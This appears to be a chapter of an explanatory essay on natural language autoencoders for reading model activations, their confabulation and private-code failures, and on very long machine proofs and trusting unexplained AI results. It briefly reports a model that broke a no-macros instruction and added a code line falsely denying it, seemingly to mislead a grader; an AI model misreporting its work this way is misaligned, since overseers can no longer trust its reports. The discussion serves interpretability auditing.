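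### Putting activations into words

An alternative is to read a model's activations and describe them in English. OpenAI researchers automated an early version of this in 2023. They had GPT-4 look at passages that strongly activated a single neuron in the older model GPT-2 and write a short label for it. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored how well the predictions matched the real activity, with 1 being a perfect match. They labelled all 307,200 neurons in the main processing layers of GPT-2's largest version, but only a little over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more.

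Even a high score could not show whether a label described what a neuron responds to or something that usually accompanies it, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. For example, if a neuron responds to accented letters, the label "French words" will predict its activity well on English and French text but fail on Spanish.

Newer methods describe a whole activation at once, meaning the full list of numbers at one point in the text and one layer of the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the best known of these, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in four or five short passages. The *reconstructor*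 receives only this description and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training doesn't require people to label what any activation means. The verbalizer earns a larger reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original, and the reconstructor learns from the same pairs of descriptions and activations.

If *a* is the original activation, *a*′ the reconstruction and *m* the average activation, the score is

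1 − ‖*a* − *a*′‖² / ‖*a* − *m*‖²,

where ‖ ‖² is the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let *a* = (5, 4), *m* = (1, 1) and *a*′ = (4, 2). The squared distance from *a* to *a*′ is 1² + 2² = 5, and from *a* to *m* it is 4² + 3² = 25. The score is 1 − 5/25 = 0.8. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstructor that ignores the description and always answers *m* scores 0. To score a whole system, researchers average both squared distances over many activations before dividing.

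When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. This alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

The descriptions have been useful in practice. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In the transcripts the team examined, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model switched to it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not really an English speaker. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

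In another case, the descriptions suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was thinking about how to mislead a grader, although its written output never mentioned one. The developers had told it to complete a task without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations could reveal something the model does not report when asked. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays by students from different countries. They asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the student's native language, using 32 wordings of the questions. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than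 when it read the text. The activations seem to have contained information that the model could not reliably put into an answer.

The verbalizer is itself a language model, however, and could add inferences of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it might describe things the activation does not contain. The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions much better from the text alone, so the descriptions could add less.

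### What a high score leaves open

The score compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. Šekrst and Geld call this the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. A description can identify the right activation without revealing its contents, just as a shelf mark lets a librarian find the right book without revealing what is in it.

The two models may therefore develop a private code. In the example with two numbers, the verbalizer might write "a sailor buys a lamp" whenever the activation is close to (5, 4), and the reconstructor might learn to output (4, 2) when given that sentence. The score would be 0.8 even if the original model had been processing a tax form.

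This happened in Dingeto's (2026) experiments in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Dingeto trained small models on stories and market transactions made from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the pair developed codes in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. One code used a detail from later in the text, which the model had not yet read when Dingeto recorded the activation, so the statement could not have been a report of what the activation contained.

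A description can also leave out something important without losing any reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) gives the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "it points left or right" rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to produce a single answer, and left and right average out to zero, just as all four directions do, so the description doesn't improve the reconstruction.

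They show that this holds in general. If all activations have length 1, as they do after the usual rescaling, the smallest average squared error the reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖,

where *μ* is the average of all activations that fit the description. In the example *μ* is zero with or without the description, so the error is 2 either way. A detail that leaves *μ* unchanged earns the verbalizer nothing, however much it would matter to a reader.

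False details often don't lower the reconstruction score either. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from descriptions written by a publicly released verbalizer, replaced each with a false alternative, and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. It got detectably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share could be higher because the test is not very sensitive, but most of the score clearly came from the general subject of the text.

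Lek and colleagues found that 76% to 93% of the claims in descriptions from four released verbalizers had no support in the source text or contradicted it. One text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description called him both Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. Another model using the same descriptions still answered simple questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, correctly 79% to 86% of the time. The error rates may overstate the problem, since a true statement about the described model's plans could count as unsupported if it went beyond the text.

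When Lek and colleagues trained three new systems, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the reconstruction score (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). These quantities all change during training, so the correlations do not prove that better reconstruction causes more errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Neither result is evidence that more training of this kind will make the descriptions true.

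Denamganaï directly measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it accurately, using one released system. The reconstructor turned each description into an activation, and the description whose activation came closest to the real one won. For 40 conversations, the verbalizer's description competed with eight descriptions of other conversations, and it won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then made one claim in a description false and compared the altered version with the original. The original won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance. A human reader would probably do worse on such pairs, because people cannot compare a description with the real activation.

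### Checks by paraphrase, replacement and intervention

Paraphrasing is the simplest test for a private code. If the code depends on particular words or their order, rewording the description without changing its meaning should ruin the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the scores dropped only slightly. Denamganaï had a separate model rewrite the descriptions, which moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards what a different activation's description would have produced.

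However, a good paraphrase preserves false statements along with true ones. If "a sailor buys a lamp" is a code, "a seaman purchases a lamp" may work just as well. Paraphrasing can rule out codes that depend on wording, but not codes that depend on false content, like those in Dingeto's experiments.

Dingeto detected those codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that was trained separately and had never seen the pair's descriptions. For the details that carried codes, the share of statements on which the reconstruction depended fell from between 53% and 89% to between 8% and 23%. The share for true statements did not fall similarly, though it should have if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

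Another objection is that the verbalizer may just reproduce the text the model was reading, which would tell people nothing new. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this with models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. A verbalizer that names the word cannot have copied it from the model's output, although it might have guessed it from the hints.

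In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used similar models but described the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's. This subtraction should remove much of what comes from the text, since both models process the same text. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the models.

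Interventions test whether the content of a description has anything to do with the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any more, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then

1. changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot";
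2. put the original and the edited description through the reconstructor;
3. subtracted one reconstruction from the other; and
4. added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation at the end of the line.

With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house" instead. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

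This is not conclusive, because adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might make the model say "mouse" in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told the model in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often, though the edit included no instruction to do so.

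The researchers conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers earn a penalty. On that reading, the experiment shows that the model can use this information, but not that the original description correctly reported a belief. An intervention also tests only the edited statement, and a description usually contains several others.

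These checks take time, so auditors also rely on rougher signs that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in descriptions of neighbouring words. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check by reading it. Nobody knows whether it also holds for claims about a model's plans or suspicions.

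### Training for truer descriptions

Developers can also reward truth directly. For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing had a second model compare the descriptions with the source text, and they rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The descriptions became considerably more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they had earlier applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is less likely to be false.

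The reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text, but auditors mostly want to know about the model's own processing. A verbalizer could become more careful in its claims about the text without becoming more reliable in its claims about the processing. The reporter in the vault example had the same difficulty, since it learned from easy questions and had to answer hard ones.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that every test result improved early in training, but the descriptions later became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstruction score kept rising. The descriptions became no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, possibly because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

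Lek and colleagues instead gave the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation along with the description, and had it remove the noise. In the example with four directions, an activation that points right might, after noise is added, look as if it points either right or up. The description "left or right" helps because it rules out "up", so the verbalizer earns a reward for it. On three models, this method kept most of the gains in usefulness, while false claims and bad writing increased less than under the standard method.

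Dingeto's solution is to change the model under study. During its training, small added components have to recover chosen facts from the activations, which forces the model to store those facts where simple methods can find them. In the artificial setting, the private codes disappeared. In a small real language model, a separate check on the activations ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The verbalizer still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. Developers must also decide in advance which facts to store and have correct labels for them, which may be feasible for known risks but doesn't help with a finding that nobody expected.

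Verbalizers also take too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, auditors have to choose which activations to describe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend being sceptical of individual factual claims in the descriptions, and consider the method especially useful for generating hypotheses during audits. The later experiments support this limited role. A description can point investigators to a possible problem, as it did with the faulty translations, and they can then confirm the problem in other ways. A lack of alarming descriptions is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have read that these tools reveal a model's "true thoughts" will treat it as proof.

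### Concepts without a human counterpart

Everything so far assumes that English has words for the model's findings. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, announced the diamond problem and describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For a diamond, such a mapping should exist even if it is hard to find. Pierucci and colleagues consider distinctions that people have no adequate concept for.

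Suppose a bank's model uses one internal pattern to predict which customers will stop repaying their loans. The set of customers for whom the pattern is active doesn't match any grouping by income, age, spending or anything else the bank's staff can name. A verbalizer would still describe the pattern in fluent English, because it was first trained on Claude's summaries and a penalty later kept it close to their style. It might write "financial stress". If that fit only four customers in five, staff would think they understood the forecast but be wrong about the rest.

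The reconstruction score might not reveal this. A score of 0.7 means 30% of the variation in the activations is missing from the reconstructions. The missing part could be noise, familiar details that did not fit into the description, or something that English cannot express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a related possibility, that a model could have a hidden trigger that it cannot put into words but that other methods can detect.

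Pierucci and colleagues propose separating the identification of patterns from their interpretation, so that researchers can report a pattern without explaining what it means. The bank could receive a report that pattern 4,117 raised a customer's estimated risk from 20% to 35% and matches no known concept. Staff could test this effect by switching the pattern off and running the model again. They might also learn to recognize the pattern from examples, as the grandmasters tried to do with AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts.

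Such a report would be more honest than "financial stress", but less helpful in deciding whether to use the forecast. If the pattern tracked something unlawful or unfair, that might go unnoticed. Pierucci and colleagues make a similar point about safety monitoring, which looks for things people have already defined, such as deception or attempts to gain power. Many research methods also start from a human concept and search for it in the model, so they mostly find concepts people already have. Finding the same pattern in several models would not make it easier to understand, since the models could all have learned the same unfamiliar distinction.

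People may often not need to understand such concepts. In the diamond example, a thief might exploit physics that no person knows, but the owners only need to know whether the diamond is still in the room. An honest reporter could tell them by translating the consequences of the attack without translating the method. This works as long as people can already name what they care about.

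## Findings that may have no short explanation

People might be unable to follow an AI finding because every explanation of it is too long, even if the model uses only familiar concepts and reports its findings honestly. If some truths have only very long derivations, people can grasp only short ones, and AI systems will find truths of this kind, then nobody will ever be able to explain some AI findings.

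A counting argument makes long derivations seem likely. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ possible descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter. Fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a description, so most strings are close to incompressible. But people do not pick their questions at random, and data can look incompressible when they are not. The digits 149162536496481100 seem to have no pattern, but they are the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, written one after another.

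### Gödel's speed-up theorem

In any formal system that includes basic arithmetic, some short statements have only very long proofs. If a statement's length set a computable limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide whether the statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can do this for all statements.

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that a stronger system can make some of these proofs dramatically shorter. In its modern form, the theorem concerns a consistent system *S* that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a program can list. Let *T* be the same system with one more axiom, which *S* cannot prove. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, there is a statement *φ* that both systems can prove and for which

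*L*ₛ(*φ*) > *f*(*L*ₜ(*φ*)),

where *L*ₛ and *L*ₜ are the lengths of the shortest proofs in *S* and *T*. For example, if *f*(*n*) = 2ⁿ and the proof in *T* has 1,000 symbols, every proof in *S* has more than 10³⁰¹.

The statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols" is true if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent. A googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If such a proof existed, Peano arithmetic could also prove that it existed, and so would prove both the statement and its negation. This argument takes a few lines, but it assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. The statement can still be proved without that assumption by listing every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and checking that none of them proves it, but that proof needs at least a googolplex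 symbols.

Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One is a statement about tree diagrams that has a short proof from stronger axioms, but the length of its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least the number written as a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

These results apply to a fixed proof system, but mathematicians can use a different one. Any statement has a one-line proof in a system that takes it as an axiom, so saying that a finding has no short proof means little until someone specifies the allowed assumptions. Adding the finding itself as an axiom would explain nothing, but mathematicians could add the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which most of them already accept and which shortens many proofs.

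A new concept can have the same effect. If you put *n* + 1 letters into *n* pigeonholes, at least one pigeonhole gets two letters. People find this easy to see because they can count. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest proof of it in resolution, a simple system of logical rules, grows exponentially with *n*. Resolution has no way to express how many letters there are, so the proof has to work through the arrangements. Stephen Cook had already shown that the proof becomes short if the rules also allow abbreviations for new combinations of statements.

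### Why 7,825?

One of the best candidates for a truth with no short proof concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that if you colour every whole number red or blue, some triple must have a single colour. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured to avoid this, but adding 7,825 makes it unavoidable.

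Anyone with a computer can check a good colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second. To show that there is none up to 7,825, a program split the 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers, and derived a contradiction in every case. This took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof file was almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues wrote that, to a human, proofs of this kind are "a giant heap of random information".

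The size of the proof file depends partly on how the researchers searched and what they recorded. Early tests suggested that the computation would take 300,000 processor hours, and adjusting the rule for splitting cases cut this to 35,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a reconstruction of the proof that took up 175 terabytes in one format and 389 terabytes in a more detailed one.

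The computation also partly explains why good colourings stop at 7,824. In every good colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour and 625 and 7,800 have the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so either colour for 7,825 would complete a one-coloured triple. This argument is easy to follow, but the only known reason those four numbers must have those colours is the computation. The blog post *how hard really is sat* (2016) lists all seven triples in which 7,825 is the largest number, finds nothing special about them, and suggests thinking of 7,825 as a tipping point.

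In *The Science of Brute Force* (2017), Heule and Kullmann call a short, provable statement "alien" if its only proofs are very long. They thought someone might find a short proof that every two-colouring contains a one-coloured Pythagorean triple, but that a short proof of the exact number, 7,825, was unlikely. The Erdős discrepancy problem, about sequences of +1s and −1s, was a precedent. A computer had found that a certain imbalance becomes unavoidable at exactly 1,161 terms, and a mathematician later proved the general result without that computation.

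Nine years later, Leng (2026), in *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples*, published a short proof of the general statement that ChatGPT had found. It starts by writing +1 for one colour and −1 for the other. If a triple *a*, *b*, *d* has both colours, two of its numbers match and the third differs, so

*c*(*a*)*c*(*b*) + *c*(*a*)*c*(*d*) + *c*(*b*)*c*(*d*) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1,

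where *c* gives the colour of each number. If no triple has a single colour, this sum is −1 for every triple, and so is its average over any collection of triples. The proof constructs collections for which the averages of the three products approach squares. Squares cannot add up to a negative number, so some triple must have a single colour.

This proof is short partly because it relies on theory that other mathematicians developed, much of it published after 2016. It also doesn't produce the number 7,825, so Heule and Kullmann's guess about the exact number still stands. Before finding the proof, ChatGPT had spent ten hours on the same question for any finite number of colours, without success.

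The three-colour problem was still unsolved in July 2026, according to *Pythagorean triples in level sets of completely multiplicative functions* (2026). Heule and Kullmann found a good three-colouring of the numbers up to ten million, so a search for the exact limit may never finish. Heule and colleagues considered a worse possibility, in which each number of colours needs its own proof and the proofs grow so quickly that no single proof could cover all of them. The general statement would then be true but unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics.

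### Chess endgames

The results in chess endgame tablebases may also have no short explanation. A tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces, and a program builds it by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards. In 2012, researchers in Moscow completed a tablebase for up to seven pieces, which takes up about 140 terabytes. In some of its positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force mate, and strong players who replay such wins cannot see a plan in most of the moves.

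A large table can still have a short explanation. The table for king and rook against king covers about 28,000 positions with the lone king to move, after allowing for symmetry. Beginners learn to win them with one method, which is to confine the lone king to a shrinking part of the board until it reaches the edge. The method wins, but not always in the fewest moves. To play the fastest win every time, a player would need far more detailed rules or the table itself.

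In both chess and the triples problem, the exact number is harder to explain than the general result. People may be able to understand why White wins, or why a one-coloured triple must appear, but the tablebase may be the only answer to why a win takes 517 moves rather than 516. John Nunn, a grandmaster and former mathematician, wrote several books of practical advice drawn from tablebases, so players have learned from them without being able to explain every move.

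### Understanding a proof in parts

A group of people may understand every part of a long derivation even if nobody can grasp the whole. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, originally took more than 10,000 pages spread over hundreds of articles. Probably no one has all of it in mind, but specialists understand different parts. One important part, the odd order theorem of 1963, has a 255-page proof, but other specialists can use its one-sentence conclusion without reading the proof. According to HeadTopics, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, suggested that researchers could study an incomprehensible machine proof the same way, one part at a time.

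This requires more than cutting the proof into pieces. At one character per byte, the world's eight billion people could split the 200-terabyte file equally and read it all in about a quarter of an hour. Each person would then know, at best, why some small set of colour choices leads to a contradiction. Nobody could say why the contradictions keep appearing, because the million cases have no short, meaningful conclusions that would help a reader understand the rest.

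The length of the derivation a person can grasp depends on how the derivation divides into parts and on what the person already knows. In a good division, each part has a conclusion short enough to pass on, and at least one person can follow the outline. But a proof could have neither short conclusions nor an outline anyone can follow, and adding readers would not help.

### Poorly explained or too long to read

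AI systems will presumably find some truths that have only long derivations, since ordinary search programs seem to have done so already. It is much less clear how often they will, because language models learn largely from proofs that people wrote and can find short proofs of results that had only long ones, as ChatGPT did for Leng.

HeadTopics also reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, in an interview before the Riemann proof, distinguished between proofs people don't understand because they are badly explained and proofs so complex that nobody could read them in a lifetime. If there was a chance of understanding a proof, Litt expected many mathematicians to try, with help from AI. He thought a proof too long to read in a lifetime would mainly increase confidence in something people already believed, and he did not think it would change a mathematician's life much.

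A person who reads ten pages of difficult mathematics a day, 250 days a year, for 50 years would read roughly 125,000 pages. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is well below that. A new proof longer than 125,000 pages may also be badly written, and a reader can't tell from its length how much of it is necessary.

Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, expected AI to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. He said that language models had patiently taught him things he did not know in his own field. If he is right, badly explained proofs may soon stop being a problem. But even an AI that explains proofs well could not shorten a proof that has no shorter version, or find a pattern that does not exist.

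### A 307-step proof that nobody understands

A proof can also resist understanding when it is short enough to read. In 2000 Stephen Wolfram used a computer to prove that all of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, follows from the single equation

((*a* · *b*) · *c*) · (*a* · ((*a* · *c*) · *a*)) = *c*.

Here *a* · *b* can stand for "not both *a* and *b*". The equation is easy to check under this reading. If *c* is false, both halves of the left side are true, so "not both" makes the whole side false. If *c* is true, the first half becomes "*a* and *b*" and the second "not *a*". These cannot both be true, so the whole side is true. The hard part is proving that every other law of Boolean algebra follows from this one equation.

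The computer's proof has 307 steps. At ten minutes a step, someone could check it in just over a week of full-time work. But 25 years later, Wolfram wrote in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* that nobody, including him, had made much progress in understanding it. So he looked closely at the 104 steps that prove *a* · *b* = *b* · *a*. Each step may use results from earlier steps, called lemmas. Without lemmas, this part of the proof would apply the original equation 83,314 times.

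Lemmas made the proof much shorter but not clearer. Wolfram could not find most of the important ones in the mathematical literature. Naming the most common expressions did not help either. He also compared computer proofs of 1,341 theorems and found 49 lemmas that all of them used. Taking those 49 as given cut the 104 steps to 51, which were still hard to follow. One language model, when asked for a proof, wrongly assumed that the order of the brackets did not matter. Language models that were given the finished proof to explain wrote general essays or repeated the steps.

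Wolfram thinks the theorem is probably a case of computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose outcome nobody can work out except by running them step by step. On this view, the theorem "just happens to be true". He may be right, but he hasn't proved it, and he has challenged others to find an explanation. His program does not always find the shortest proof. When he tested it on statements that he knew had two-step proofs, it most often gave proofs with four steps. The language models he used are also nearly two years old or more, and today's are much stronger.

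Other machine proofs suggest that a proof's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (2019) describes a 624-step proof, twice as long as Wolfram's, that a program took almost seven hours to find. The researchers searched it for useful lemmas and found a small set from which the program could prove the result in a fraction of a second. They then wrote a short proof for human readers. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that in the Robbins problem, another question about Boolean algebra, the step mathematicians had been missing has a 13-line derivation.

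### Checking without ever knowing

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, claims more generally that an observer with limited capacity can face a "Check-but-never-Know" situation. People can easily check that a much more powerful system has won a game of Go, for example, but they can understand how it won only by breaking its strategy into steps they can handle. If the strategy is irreducible, no such steps exist, and people can only memorize what the system did.

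Li derives the limit from physics. Erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, so a brain with a limited power supply can process only so many bits a second. But this limit is too high to matter here. Using Li's figure of about 20 watts for a person, at body temperature, the formula gives a limit of about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. That is more than four million times as many bits each second as the 200-terabyte proof contains. People have trouble with long proofs because of their memory, attention and reading speed, which the formula doesn't take into account.

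The conclusion also depends on the strategy being irreducible, which Li assumes but does not prove for any real system. Earlier in the paper, Li argues that limited agents cope with a complicated world by dividing it into parts they can handle. Specialists understand the classification of finite simple groups in this way, so a limit on any one step does not by itself make the whole incomprehensible. Li's own example is a move by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as decisive. They learned something about the move's purpose, though perhaps not everything the program had computed.

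### The shortened Riemann proof

The Riemann proof seemed to be a strong example of a finding beyond human reach when Alpöge released it, but five days later Sernau's team released a proof less than a hundredth as long. In the original announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge had written of his strong intuition that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately".

The shortest proof of a result can be no longer than the first one found, but it may be much shorter. A system that stops at its first success does not look for a shorter proof. *Vanquishing the XCB Question* reports shortening a computer-assisted proof in logic from 71 steps to 25.

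People's first proofs can also be much longer than necessary. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument, which had a gap, that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. Niels Henrik Abel proved this in six pages in 1824. But such examples are easier to remember than proofs that stayed long. The proof of the odd order theorem still fills two books after decades of simplification.

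A long explanation is better evidence that no short one exists after many people have tried to shorten it. Fifty years of work on the four colour theorem have produced no proof that people can check by hand, so there may well not be one, although new mathematics could still provide it. The first version of the Riemann proof had not been through such attempts, so its length was weaker evidence.

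## Accepting a result that nobody understands

When the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the Riemann proof on 21 November, nobody could yet explain in ordinary mathematical language why it worked. Mathematicians could still believe the theorem and cite it. Whether a journal should have published it then is a separate question, as is whether a hospital should use a treatment that an AI system found and nobody can explain.

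### Knowledge at second hand

Most of what people know already rests on reasoning they have not followed. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if you have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe a claim, then you have good reasons to believe it too, even if you do not know the other person's reasons or could not follow them. A patient who insisted on diagnosing themselves would probably do worse than a doctor, and Hardwig concluded that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

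Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. The work took well over a hundred person-years, and some authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Either each author could know the result without having all the evidence, or the group knew something that none of its members did.

Still, someone could defend each part of that report. A mathematician who trusted the Riemann proof on 21 November was trusting people who had run the checkers, and who in turn trusted the checkers. *Of Opaque Oracles* (Ortmann, 2025) argues that relying on AI requires only established reliability. In reply, Heidari and Mohseni's *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) considers it important that people can question a human expert, hold the expert to account and contest the answer, while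 an AI result that no one understands leaves a gap in what the whole community understands.

Ortmann seems right about the narrow question of belief. A kernel doesn't have reasons the way a physicist does, but users have at least as much reason to believe a result from a program that accepts only valid proofs as one they take on a physicist's word. Heidari and Mohseni largely grant this, since they allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge. But users can't learn from a reliable program how to adapt the argument to a new case.

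Similar questions arise between co-authors. In *AI-generated conference submissions*, a thread on a type theory mailing list, one contributor thought it fine to submit a paper containing a co-author's proof that you have not checked or do not understand, as long as you trust the co-author's honesty and judgement. The contributor added that current rules clearly do not allow this when the "co-author" is an AI system, because nobody permits such systems to take responsibility for what they do. Michael Shulman, writing in the same thread (2026), thought that a paper's authors share the duty to understand it. On that reading, at least one author must understand each proof, but the others need not.

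### How a novice can judge an expert

Hardwig's principle does not cover how someone who cannot follow an expert could have good reasons to trust that expert. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each one, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

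Novices can rarely judge an expert's premises, but Goldman suggested that they can notice which experts answer objections and which avoid them. This kind of evidence works poorly for AI, because language models can argue fluently for either side of a question. Wen and colleagues also found that training models on people's approval can make their wrong answers more convincing.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds nothing. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and a proof has an even chance of being correct. One approval raises that chance to 90%. Approval from a second, equally accurate reviewer raises it to about 99% if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If the second reviewer always repeats the first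 one's verdict, the chance stays at 90%. Ten copies of one model are closer to this last case than to ten independent reviewers, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Proof checkers do better here because nanoda and Lean's own kernel are separate programs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean also works very differently from Claude, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

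A model's closest equivalent to a credential is its result on a test that outsiders set and graded. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes one such test, the First Proof project. For its second batch, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Experts refereed the answers of four AI systems. For seven of the problems, at least one system's answer passed. This is good evidence that such systems can do research mathematics, but the combined result overstates how often any one system is right, which is what a user with one answer from one system needs to know.

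A model has no salary to protect, but its training rewarded it for something, and the company that releases its results has its own interests. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) repeats Tom's Hardware's observation that the announcement came in the week Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and, according to Hindustan Times, said that a cynical reading of it was false. Readers would have to weigh this if they had only his word to go on, but not if they had run nanoda on the proof.

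Track records carry over best. In one of Goldman's examples, a novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. But complete records are hard to get. Tao complains that developers announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and how much people helped. A record also applies only to one model, and developers replace their models every few months.

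Users need much less of this evidence about the AI system when its result comes with a certificate. They still need some about the people who compared the formal statement with the intended claim and those who wrote the checkers. These people are ordinary experts, so Goldman's list applies to them as usual.

Alpöge's joke about the length of his proof shows the difference between relying on testimony and relying on the kernel. He joked that the written version was 250,000 pages long, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000. People who repeated the larger figure had taken Alpöge's word for it and were wrong for three days. The joke did not affect anyone who relied on the kernel for the truth of the theorem.

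### Tao's rule

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* observes that for most of the history of mathematics, convincing people of a result meant explaining it to them, because only someone who followed a proof could check it. Software now makes it possible to convince people without explaining the result. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, argues that a proof without the explanation is unfinished.

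In his essay, dated August 2026 and based on a public lecture, Tao assumes that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from a solved problem. If they only wanted as many solutions as possible, many would be wrong, so they also want verification. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so they want it explained clearly too. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept the result, and finally work it into the standard theory that students learn. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable. Many applications become feasible only once it is complete, and AI models were trained on material it produced.

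He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a result should not be published unless its authors show they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would also treat even a formally verified proof as unfinished if nobody can explain it properly.

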